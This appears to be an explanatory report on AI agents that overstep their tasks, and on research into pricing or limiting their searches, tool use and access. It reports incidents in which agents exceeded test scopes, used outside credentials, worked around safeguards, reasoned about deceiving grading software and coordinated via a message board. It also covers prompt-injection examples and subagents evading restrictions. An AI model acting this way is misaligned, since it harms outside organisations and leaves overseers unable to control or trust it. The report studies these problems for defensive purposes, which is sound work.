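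The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded a much higher rate. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access deliberately turned on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

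| Setting | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 | Scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files | 39% |
| Weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 | The same | 3.1% |
| UK government test, Mythos 5 | Runs with unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders | 21% |
| Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 | Completions in which the model worked around a safeguard | Under 0.01% |
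| Anthropic's wide search, many models | Transcripts with a serious intrusion into real systems | About 1 in 120 million |

None of these figures is the probability that an agent will overstep in a typical office. The last figure is tiny because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to break into outside systems. The 21% comes from a test in which the model was looking for protected data and could reach a real network. Estimating a base rate would require knowing how often agents in ordinary use have both a reason and an opportunity to overstep.

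The counts also depend on what people notice. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents using the improvised message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. The company connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught its recent cases. One was a low-severity incident in which Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The internal audit had little coverage of very long tasks or of several agents working together, and the Hugging Face incident involved both.

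The incidents also cannot be used to rank the models. The research model did more of the damage at Hugging Face than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but a fair comparison would need equal numbers of runs on the same tasks. Among these records, only the test in the weakened sandbox ran several models in the same kind of scenario.

### Motive

The four incidents that Anthropic itself found all happened in tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions could have mistaken a real company's computers for part of the exercise. Its access would still have been unauthorised, but it would not have knowingly broken a rule.

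In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the faulty setup. The models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI similarly describes its agents as trying to solve the evaluation. Both companies describe agents that overstepped to finish their assigned tasks, and neither account requires the agents to have a general desire for knowledge.

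An agent that wanted access for later purposes might leave a similar record, because it would also copy credentials and read private files. It would help to know whether an agent stopped once it had its answer or kept collecting things it couldn't use for any assigned task. Even then, the Hugging Face agents would be hard to judge, because they were also collecting for one another.

OpenAI relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which was very explicit about trying to deceive their grading software. Such reasoning may become less reliable as evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

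## Experiments that train or instruct agents to stop

Small language models kept calling a broken search tool even after researchers told them that each call would lose them points. An agent can ignore such a penalty because it lacks a good estimate of what another search is worth, or because it has one and does not act on it. Some remedies help the agent calculate this value while it works, some change its training, and some let other software decide when to stop.

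It is easier to make an agent search less than to show that it now searches when a search is worthwhile and stops when it is not. An agent that searches less on some tasks and more on others, or that changes its behaviour when a search takes more or fewer resources, provides better evidence of this than an overall drop in searches.

### Giving the agent the odds

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a version of Weitzman's boxes. One of three boxes held a prize worth 1. The agent could check a box or name the one it thought held the prize, and each check multiplied its eventual reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When two boxes are left, checking either one reveals where the prize is, so the agent should check only if γ exceeds the probability that the prize is in the likelier box. The discount takes more from a larger prize, so raising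 the prize does not make checking more worthwhile, as it would if each check subtracted a fixed amount.

The researchers varied γ and the probabilities across 100 examples and compared the agent's actions with a reference policy.

| What the agent had | Matched the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, reasoning off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning on | 23% | 0.476 |
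| Probabilities, reasoning off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, reasoning on | 94% | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |

An agent without the probabilities could not have followed a policy that depends on them, so its low score does not show poor judgment. Comparing the two agents that had the probabilities is more informative. Without training, the model could weigh a penalty against the probabilities if it had both and could reason before acting.

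Outside such puzzles, the odds have to be estimated. For 1,000 questions about obscure facts, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was that it could answer correctly from memory, then adjusted its stated confidence using its accuracy on other questions. The adjustment reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. The agent could then answer immediately or retrieve a document first, but retrieval multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65.

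| Strategy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Reward after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent decides, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides, with corrected confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

With the corrected figure, the agent retrieved slightly more often, so its higher reward came from choosing better when to retrieve. The gain was small, about a quarter of the gain from turning reasoning on. Accuracy was lower than with constant retrieval, as it should be when retrieving reduces the reward by at least 35%.

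This way of scoring can also encourage invented answers, because a wrong answer scores zero, the same as no answer. Suppose retrieval multiplies the reward by 0.1 and leads to a correct answer 58% of the time. The expected reward for retrieving is then 0.058, so the agent scores better by answering from memory whenever it has more than about a 6% chance of being right. An agent that follows this rule perfectly will give many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. To prevent that, the designer would also have to deduct points for wrong answers or reward the agent for declining to answer when it is unsure.

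Ding and colleagues tested training on a coding task. The agent had to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values, though the file's name gave hints. It could run a small test to learn one feature of the format, or run its full program to see whether it worked. Each option had its own discount.

Reinforcement learning on the discounted reward cut the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 and raised accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7%. But the trained agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the program, even when testing reduced the reward by a relatively large amount.

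The researchers then gave the agent probabilities from a small separate network that predicted the format from the file's name and got 67% of the features right. An agent trained with these probabilities ran 1.98 tests on average, and its choice of whether to test first did vary with the relative prices. Its reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for ordinary training. Training covered a similar range of relative prices, so this is not evidence that the agent would adapt to prices outside that range.

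### Calculating whether to ask a user

Software around the model can do the weighing instead. The agent that Dong and colleagues built asks a question only if its calculated value exceeds the penalty for asking. They compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, agents that asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold, and agents whose prompt told them to judge for themselves. The self-judging agents did worse than the more structured ones. For the others, the researchers tried nine settings at each price and kept the best. These are the scores on the guessing game with animals and diseases, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

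| Price per question | Agent that calculates value | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When questions were penalized most heavily, the best alternative was to ask nothing, and the model scored below it. An agent with accurate estimates would do at least as well as asking nothing on average, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The model therefore probably overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the higher stakes made errors about diseases matter more.

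The method needs no training, and it needs no new threshold when the penalty for asking a question changes. Dong and colleagues also used it for flight booking and online shopping. Whether it works on a new task depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are there. Moderately overestimating the value of a question makes little difference when the penalty is low, because most questions are worth asking anyway, but when the penalty is high it leads the agent to ask questions it should have skipped.

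### Several agents and one busy person

When an agent asks a user a question, it also delays anyone else who needs that user. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that rely on the same person for answers. Each agent lacks a fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records, do work that does not depend on the fact, or wait. The person is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period.

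Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that a search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p · α · (1 − α)^k / [ 1 − p + p · (1 − α)^k ]

Each failure makes it more likely that the fact is not there. Suppose an agent has finished its other work, has asked its question and finds that the person is busy. It should search again only if

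q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

where c is the price of a search, η is the price of the person's time in answering, and w is the price of each period of delay. A successful search saves the person from answering and saves the agent an average wait of 1/a periods. With p = 0.6, α = 0.5, a = 0.5, w = η = 1 and c = 0.1, the chance of success starts at 30%. After five failures it is about 2%, and the agent should stop. Most of the agents with the broken search tool did not respond to accumulated failures in this way.

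An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, giving an agent one more unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

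To account for the delay agents cause each other, Wang and colleagues calculate the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing the person. The "price of shared attention" for a pair is the extra penalty that results from sharing. Suppose two agents can only wait, and each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent agent waits an extra two periods on average, so the price is 2.

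In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a controller that used these prices came within 0.07% of the lowest possible total cost on average. It saved 18% to 31% compared with three simple rules, such as always asking or searching exactly once before asking. Most of that saving came from weighing searches against questions within each task, since a controller that did this for each task separately came within 1.24% of the optimum. Pricing shared attention mattered more in larger sets, saving 12% with 48 tasks.

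Wang and colleagues also ran the controller with LLM agents that handled purchases. The agents extracted every quote correctly, chose the right supplier every time, and always recognised whether a search had found the missing requirement. But the controller determined when each agent searched or asked, so the experiment does not test whether the agents could decide this themselves. The controller also had the true probabilities. In simulations with wrong probabilities, its total cost was usually close to the optimum but up to 10% above it in individual cases.

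### Charging for calls during training

If training teaches an agent when to stop, nobody has to supply probabilities or run a calculation each time. The result depends on what the reward penalizes. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model trained to answer chemistry questions with a set of tools. One version of the reward gave credit for needed calls but did not penalize extra ones. The agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, although 3.15 were enough. Half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts it reached its call limit without answering.

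Adding precision to the reward solved the problem. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were needed. The new reward was an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of needed calls that the agent made. An agent that makes all three needed calls and one extra scores 0.86 instead of 1. With this reward, the agent's average number of calls came within 0.1 of the right average, and the agent always finished. Like the training that taught small models to prefer narrow tools, this reward penalises a particular kind of call. The reward works only if the designer has a list of the right calls for every training question.

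Without such a list, a designer can penalize every search. *SAAS* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty sharply reduced searches, but the agent began to avoid ones it needed. It was less accurate than an agent rewarded only for correct answers, and training collapsed at around step 250. The right amount of searching also changed during training, because the model became able to answer more questions from memory.

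Penalizing tool use can succeed under other conditions. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes an earlier method, OTC, that reduced tool use while keeping accuracy competitive. However, the paper cautions that a strong penalty early in training may stop an agent from trying its tools often enough to learn when they help. An agent that skips a search it needs has to guess or decline to answer. A score based only on accuracy counts a wrong guess the same as declining, so it will not show whether a penalty has led the agent to invent answers.

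*LightSearcher* (2025) proposes a more selective penalty, which applies only to questions the model can answer from memory. For each question, the method records the fewest calls used in any successful attempt, and later attempts lose reward if they use more. This avoids penalizing the searches that difficult questions need, but a lucky guess could set the minimum at zero, and the agent would then lose reward for looking up an answer it did not know.

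Other designers worry that their agents give up too soon. *LexiHorizon* (2026) increases the reward for an answer by 0.5% for each tool call, up to a limit of 15% after 30 calls. An answer that earns no reward gets no bonus, however much the agent searched. But an agent that has found the right answer after 3 calls can still increase its reward by making 27 more, unless those calls trigger a separate penalty for repetitive behaviour.

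### Correcting searches in both directions

Penalizing an agent for each search discourages needed searches along with useless ones. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents with a controller that could cut short or prolong their searching. After each search, the controller scored how new and how useful the results were. If the score stayed low for long enough, the controller inserted an instruction to stop. If the agent tried to finish while its results were still useful and it was not yet confident of the correct answer, the controller instructed it to search once more.

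The controller intervened less and less during training and not at all in the final tests. The agent also learned to read a passage's title and first sentence before deciding whether to open the rest. The reward deducted points for misusing tools or ignoring the controller, but not for each search.

Xiong and colleagues tested the smaller of their two agents, with 3 billion parameters, on questions that mostly need one fact (Natural Questions) and on questions that combine several (HotpotQA):

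| Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average searches, trained without the controller | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Average searches, trained with it | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy, trained with it | 53.3% | 40.2% |
| Accuracy if forced to search once more | 51.8% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy without its last search | 40.1% | 29.4% |

The agent searched less on the simpler questions and more on the harder ones, so it had not just learned to make fewer calls. Its stopping points were also good on average, since accuracy fell with one search fewer or one more. Compulsory searches also sometimes made GPT-OSS-120B perform worse.

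The agents trained on these two sets of questions and also improved on five others. Across all seven, the smaller agent's average accuracy was 8.6 points higher than that of a version of Search-R1 built on the same kind of model, and the 7-billion-parameter agent's was 9.4 points higher than that of its counterpart. The larger agent led a stronger version of Search-R1, which started from a different variant of the model, by only 4.7 points. On Musique, whose questions each require several linked facts, the smaller agent's accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 11.8%.

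The controller accounted for much of the improvement. The smaller agent averaged 41.1% with the complete method, 35.5% with the controller and a plain reward for correct answers, and 30.3% with the more elaborate reward but no controller. All seven tests used factual questions answered from the same copy of Wikipedia, so they do not show whether the skill would carry over to other tools. The tests also did not vary the price of a search.

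### Learning from pairs of histories

An agent trained on examples of good stopping may learn the wrong cue. For example, it may learn to stop after a certain length, because successful searches tend to be long by the time they end. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) removed this cue by training on pairs of conversations between a simulated doctor and patient. After each answer, the model had to decide whether a separate diagnostic model had enough information.

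The researchers built each pair as follows:

1. Find a point where one question and its answer raise the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%. Label this history "stop".
2. Replace that question and answer with another pair that leaves the success rate below 30%. Label the altered history "continue".
3. Have GPT-4o write an explanation of why each label is right, and include it in the training example.

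The two histories are equally long and differ in a single exchange, so only what the patient said can explain the different labels.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs stopped at better moments than the original model or one trained on ordinary examples. It also made more correct diagnoses than a rule that always asked a fixed number of questions equal to the model's average. In three conversations examined closely, the model with ordinary training became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said, while a model trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just when the decisive answer arrived. This is direct evidence, though from only three conversations, that the pairs taught the model to use the content of the conversation.

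The skill partly carried over to 200 dermatology cases, which were unlike the training cases. The model still did better than the baseline of asking a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. The original model and the one with ordinary training both did worse than that baseline.

The explanations had mixed effects. In a test of 102 histories, half of them altered, a model trained on pairs without explanations made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the full method and 56.7% for the original model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model without explanations had fitted its training examples too closely. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity did better with the full method, at 77.4% compared with 64.5%, but that result comes from only about 30 histories.

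Adding reinforcement learning made the conversations longer. The reward favoured stopping once a correct diagnosis was at least as likely as a wrong one, and it included no penalty for asking questions. The paired examples include no such penalty either. The trained model can judge whether it has enough information, but it has not learned to accept a less certain diagnosis when the penalty for each question rises.

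### A search among fourteen options

Gathering information can also lower the result of the task, so that an agent rewarded only for its final result has to learn to gather information sparingly. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 simulated problems in stock control, delivery routing and negotiation. The model received a single reward at the end of each problem, based on how close it came to the best possible result. They then tested it on other kinds of problem, including Weitzman's boxes.

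In one of these tests, the agent could inspect up to 14 options before claiming one. The original model and the trained one both found an option worth 93.29 early on and eventually claimed it. The original model first inspected all 14, which deducted 134 from that value and left it with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, reasoning that more inspections would lower its net value unless it found something dramatically better, which seemed unlikely. Its inspections deducted 27, leaving it with 66.29.

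The original model's search was wasteful by its own objective because its inspections cost more than the prize was worth. The trained model may also have searched too long. With perfect hindsight, it would have inspected only the winning option and ended at about 93.

Shen and colleagues present the case as an illustration, and the average results on this kind of problem are much weaker. Over 100 such problems, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, on a scale where inspecting everything scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1. On a related problem, in which the agent sees options one at a time and cannot return to one it has passed, the score rose from 0.350 to 0.767. Taking the first option scores 0 on that problem, so some of the gain may have come from looking for longer.

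In another pair of attempts, training corrected the opposite error, stopping too early. The agent had to choose products to stock over seven periods and could uncover the true profit of each of eight items. The original model identified this information as necessary but uncovered only four of the profits before it began to commit its budget, and it scored 0. The trained model uncovered all eight and scored 1. In these examples, training did more than reduce the number of inspections. However, all the results come from a single training run, and the price never changed within the same problem. Such a change would test the agent's judgment more directly.

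### Choosing the tools before the agent starts

A designer can also leave the agent as it is and limit the tools it receives. Many agent systems already rank tools by how relevant they seem to a request. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, add a layer of software that decides how far down the ranking to go. For a task x and a set of tools A, the payoff is

U(A, x) = 1{G ⊆ A} − λ · Σ cⱼ

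where G is the set of tools the task requires. The first term is 1 if A contains all of them and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the price cⱼ of every tool in A, and λ sets how heavily prices count.

Relevance scores are not enough to maximise this payoff when prices differ. In a simpler case where the values of tools add up, suppose one tool has a value of 0.6 and a price of 5, and another has a value of 0.4 and a price of 1. With λ = 0.2, including the first changes the payoff by 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and including the second by 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. The agent should get only the cheaper tool, but any relevance cutoff that admits it also admits the expensive one.

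If a task needs three tools, having only two of them doesn't help, so looking only one tool ahead could again mean stopping too early. Feng and colleagues therefore train their layer to compare stopping now with the best result from any longer list of tools. They train it on past tasks whose required tools are known and weight each mistake in proportion to the value it would lose.

On 67 customer-service tasks for a shop, with λ = 0.12, the average payoffs were as follows:

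| How the tools were chosen | Equal prices | Unequal prices |
|---|---|---|
| The same number for every task | 0.277 | 0.219 |
| Tuned cutoff on relevance | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| Tuned cutoff on relevance divided by price | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| Predicting whether the list is already sufficient | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Feng and colleagues' layer | 0.400 | 0.331 |
| Best possible stopping point | 0.513 | 0.450 |

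The layer's lead over the two tuned cutoffs was too small to rule out chance. It clearly beat the prediction of whether the list was sufficient, which ignores the next tool's price and whether that tool would complete the set. With λ = 0.20 and very unequal prices, it also beat four cutoffs that needed no training, by 0.10 to 0.21. The proof that relevance alone can fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fails badly at moderate prices.

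Results varied across other domains. On 639 office tasks, the layer had the best average, at 0.660 compared with 0.644 for the best cutoff. On 28 airline tasks, dividing relevance by price did better, at 0.507 compared with the layer's 0.483. On telecom tasks, the layer averaged −0.001, no better than giving the agent no tools. The researchers split each domain's tasks between training and testing, so the results don't show whether a layer trained on shop requests could handle airline ones.

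When an agent actually carried out the shop tasks, the layer gave it an average of 4.4 of the seven information-reading tools. The agent succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 58% when it had all seven, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out a needed tool did much more harm, cutting the success rate from 67% with exactly the required tools to 24% with one of them removed. The layer fixes its list before any tool runs, so it cannot restore a missing tool if the agent's first results show that the task needs it.

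## What a price on information can and cannot restrain

Feng and colleagues attached a penalty to each tool to save resources, but a penalty could also serve as a safety measure. If agents gather knowledge because it helps with almost any goal, a designer could discourage this by reducing their payoff for everything they learn.

### The case for charging

A small price is enough to stop an agent from gathering information of little value. In Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps recounting its paperclips, a deduction of one millionth per check stopped the recounting. More generally, an agent's queries can never be worth more in total than the value of perfect information (VPI), so an agent that loses c per query will make at most VPI/c queries on average. In the first worked example, VPI was 0.30, so at a price of 0.05 the agent would run at most six tests on average. This limit follows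 from the definitions, provided that the agent maximises its payoff after deductions and the deduction applies to everything it learns.

With a price on information, the designer doesn't need a list of forbidden facts, which nobody could complete, and the agent can still learn anything worth more to it than the price.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested a similar penalty on reasoning. Each bit flipped inside the system would lower the agent's utility, very slightly at first and then more steeply as processing grows. Kulveit expected this to work best alongside other safeguards, in an AI that is meant to stay limited. Kulveit also suggested penalising mutual information between the AI and distant parts of the world, such as an asteroid, to discourage the AI from seizing resources. Mutual information rises both when the AI changes the asteroid and when it learns about it,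 so this would also penalise learning things unrelated to the task. Both suggestions are conjectures, with no proof or experiment to support them.

A rising price has one clear advantage over a flat one: it limits how many more files an agent opens when it values them more. Suppose the price of opening the kth file is 0.001 × 2^k. An agent opens 6 files if each is worth 0.1 to it, and 13 if each is worth 10. At a flat price of 0.2 per file, the same increase in value would take the agent from opening no files to opening all of them.

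### High stakes and hopeless tasks

The most direct objection to a fixed price is that, under the stopping rules above, it restrains an agent less as the stakes rise. A price of 11 would keep the agent from opening files worth 10 each, but also from opening any useful file worth less than 11.

One reply is to take a share of the reward instead of a fixed amount, as Ding and colleagues did with their boxes, so that higher stakes no longer weaken the price. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p₀ if it doesn't read a file and p₁ if it does, and reading multiplies its reward by γ. It reads the file only if γ · p₁ is greater than p₀. The share needed to deter the agent therefore depends on its chances without the file:

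| Chance of success without the file | Chance with the file | Share of the reward that deters reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 99.9% |

If an agent has almost no chance of succeeding honestly, only a price close to the whole reward will deter it, and that price would also stop nearly all useful reading. Agents may be especially likely to overstep when their honest chances are this low. For instance, most of the tasks that came up on the message board of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were ones no model had ever solved.

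### Bits and calls do not measure danger

When information has a fixed price per unit, the total charge depends on how uncertain the agent is, not on what it could do with the answer. Suppose an agent wants a random 40-bit password that would give it access worth 20 points. The password contains 40 × 0.693 = 27.7 nats. At 0.5 points per nat, the charge is 13.9 points, so the agent obtains the password for a net gain of 6.1 points.

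A table of 1,000 random digits contains 2,303 nats, so at the same rate an agent loses 1,151 points for learning it. That is about 83 times as many as it loses for the password, even if the table is harmless. The agent loses at most 0.35 points for learning whether a particular patient has a particular disease, because the answer is a single yes or no. It also loses fewer points for the password as it gets better at guessing. If it has narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 equally likely ones, it loses only 3.5 points for learning the password.

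Raising the price doesn't solve the problem. If the access were worth 100 points and the agent had to buy the whole password or none of it, the price would have to be about 3.6 points per nat to deter the purchase. At that price, finding out which of two equally likely options is right would cost 2.5 points, so the agent would never pay to find out when a right answer was worth only 1 point.

A price per call has a different fault because it encourages broad requests, as it would have in Yang and colleagues' tests. At 0.05 per call, looking up ten customers one at a time costs 0.5, while downloading the whole customer database in one call costs 0.05.

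An obvious way to discourage unnecessary requests is to put a price on each item of data. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a working system in which local software releases data fields one at a time to a planning model in the cloud and deducts each one from a privacy budget. Across 60 tasks, four different planning models used between 58% and 62% of the budget on average. The similarity suggests that the local software's disclosure policy, rather than the models' behaviour, determined the spending. The budget therefore worked as an accounting rule, and the result is not evidence that a price made any model more restrained. A method that only removed personal identifiers scored 16.5% on the same measure because it sent less structured data, but it also leaked raw content, which the measure did not count.

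### Facts the agent never reads

An agent can also learn by reasoning. Tarsney says an agent acquires information when it improves its reasoning and so extracts more from the evidence it already has. In the technical sense, however, a conclusion drawn from data adds no information about the world beyond what the data contained, so a price per bit, file or call does not apply to it.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily agents draw such conclusions. Each agent received two tables of ten records, one anonymised, with exactly one person in both. In one version of the test, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more, and did not ask the agent to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records anyway in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue. The rate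 was 25% to 50% for o4-mini and 0% to 25% for GPT-5. The task needed both tables, so a charge for reading them would have been the same whether or not the agent made the link.

In another test, the agents had to find a person's anonymous record among those of 1,000 Netflix users, using only two film ratings with noise added. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a matching program designed for this purpose.

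Kulveit's charge on processing would apply to inferences as well as to reading. But comparing two ten-row tables takes very little processing, so the charge would not measure danger either. It could also discourage agents from thinking about when to stop, though Ding and colleagues' agent followed the best policy far more often when it could reason first.

An instruction worked better. When Ko and colleagues added a privacy prompt, Claude 4.5's average rate of linking records on ordinary business questions fell from 77% to 7%, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user named a person to look for, the prompt cut the linking rate from 98% to 3%, but the task-completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

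### Helpers and later tasks

A price on one agent's learning may not apply to the agent's helpers. In *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis*, Stuart Armstrong, who studies ways of controlling AI, argues that building a powerful subagent would serve many of the goals an AI could have, and tends to evade restrictions on the original agent, such as limits on the resources it may use. In *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful, he applies this to agents penalized for gaining power, which in many circumstances could build a subagent without triggering the penalty. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays for information could send one message asking another agent to read a thousand files and report the answer.

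The designer can also charge the agent's helpers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a system of priced permissions in which subagents share their parent's budget. This works for helpers that get their access through the same system, but not for an outside service or a person who passes on what they know.

A price also restrains an agent less when the agent can keep the information and reuse it. Suppose the password above were worth only 0.5 points per task. At a price of 13.9 points, it isn't worth buying for one task, but an agent that expects to use it for 28 tasks should buy it. So should 28 agents that can share it and split the price. The limit of VPI/c still holds, but VPI must now include the information's value in every later task, which the designer may not be able to foresee.

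A designer could instead charge the agent for every minute it keeps its access. Parkinson and colleagues' system does this, and the agent can save money by giving up access early. But ending access doesn't make the agent forget what it has read, so the system also records the kinds of data the agent has handled. That record lasts until someone discards the agent's whole working context.

### Prices weighted by sensitivity

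If a uniform price doesn't track danger, the designer could charge more for dangerous access. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that intelligence staff pay for access to documents in tokens, with riskier access costing more. One token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day.

Parkinson and colleagues adapt this to agents. The price per minute of the access that an agent holds is

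ρ = s · Σ h · w

where the sum runs over all the permissions it has beyond a small free allowance. The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a system. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on three warning signs: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change things. It is 1.5 if one of these is present and 3 if two are. A fixed rule forbids all three together at any price.

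In the paper's worked example, a coding assistant reads a public message containing a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Every minute, the assistant asks to read another private repository, or project folder. The first costs 3.5 units per minute. Access to eight costs 49.3 units per minute in total, and the assistant can't afford a ninth. When the budget of 600 units runs out, the software withdraws access to all eight. By then, the assistant has had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes.

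The budget limited how much private code the assistant could read, but the fixed rule kept it from publishing any. The budget would have restrained a more selective agent even less, because reading the first repository for one minute uses less than 1% of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate their model, so the example is not evidence of how real agents behave.

The budget limits the agent's spending whatever its goals are, because software outside the agent enforces it. The budget refills at 5 units per minute, so the agent can spend at most 600 + 300 = 900 units in any hour unless the owner grants more. That is enough for at most 15 read permissions, even at the lowest price. But copying a secret takes only seconds, so limiting total access does not limit harm. Prices can also reveal which files are sensitive. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that showing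 only broad price bands might help.

Agents may respond to such prices even when nobody enforces them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran Yang and colleagues' 544 tasks with eight models. They labeled each tool's description with the kind of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but deducted nothing when the agent used the tool. With these labels, the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B chose a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. A control label giving the tool's typical response time did not reduce the rate for any model.

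Most of this improvement was only a delay. Four of the models tried more of the narrow tools first, met the temporary errors built into the test, and then used a broad tool. An instruction to prefer the least access and to retry after errors did more to prevent this. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without using a broad tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Costs shown | Instruction | Both |
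|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |

For three of these models, costs and the instruction worked better together than either did alone. The instruction gives the agent a reason to prefer narrow tools, and the costs may help it identify them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose comparing visible costs alone with visible costs backed by an enforced budget, but nobody has yet reported such a test.

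### Fixed limits on access

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) combined a risk-weighted price with a fixed limit and varied the price. Its software plans which tools a task needs and adds a penalty for each tool of λ times 0, 1 or 4, depending on the tool's risk. A separate gate hides risky tools from the agent until a trusted step authorises them. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a trusted check confirms the recipient.

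The test used a simulated agent that always obeyed planted instructions if it had the tools to. The gate kept unauthorised tools hidden at every value of λ, and no attack succeeded. Changing λ affected only how many tasks the agent completed, which was 89% when λ was 0.5 or lower and 100% when it was 1 or higher. With an earlier method that had neither the price nor the gate, 25% of attacks succeeded. Tests on seven real language models gave the same result, with 25% of attacks succeeding without the gate and none with it. In this system, the gate's fixed limit stopped the attacks, while the price helped the agent find a permitted route.

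The gate stopped working when the planted text could forge an authorisation, and it depends on people labelling the risky tools correctly. It also rates each tool separately, so it can miss tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

A fixed limit avoids the main problem with the password example. If the agent cannot reach the password, it doesn't matter whether the access is worth 20 points or 20 million. But this is true only if the agent cannot get around the limit. The agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to get around restrictions on internet access, and an agent with more to gain has more reason to look for a flaw in such restrictions.

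Limits also have to match the task, and an agent's tasks change. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would prevent an attacker from exploiting the extra access, but the user's next request might be to fix a program, which requires write permission. If the assistant has to ask for each new permission, the user may stop paying attention. One company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

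Designers can restrict an agent more precisely than by listing the tools it may use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits that control which tools an agent can see, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, restrict which recipient or file a call may name, cap how much data comes back, and restrict what a subagent inherits. It recommends measuring how many attacks a limit stops, how often it blocks legitimate work, and how much effort it requires from users.

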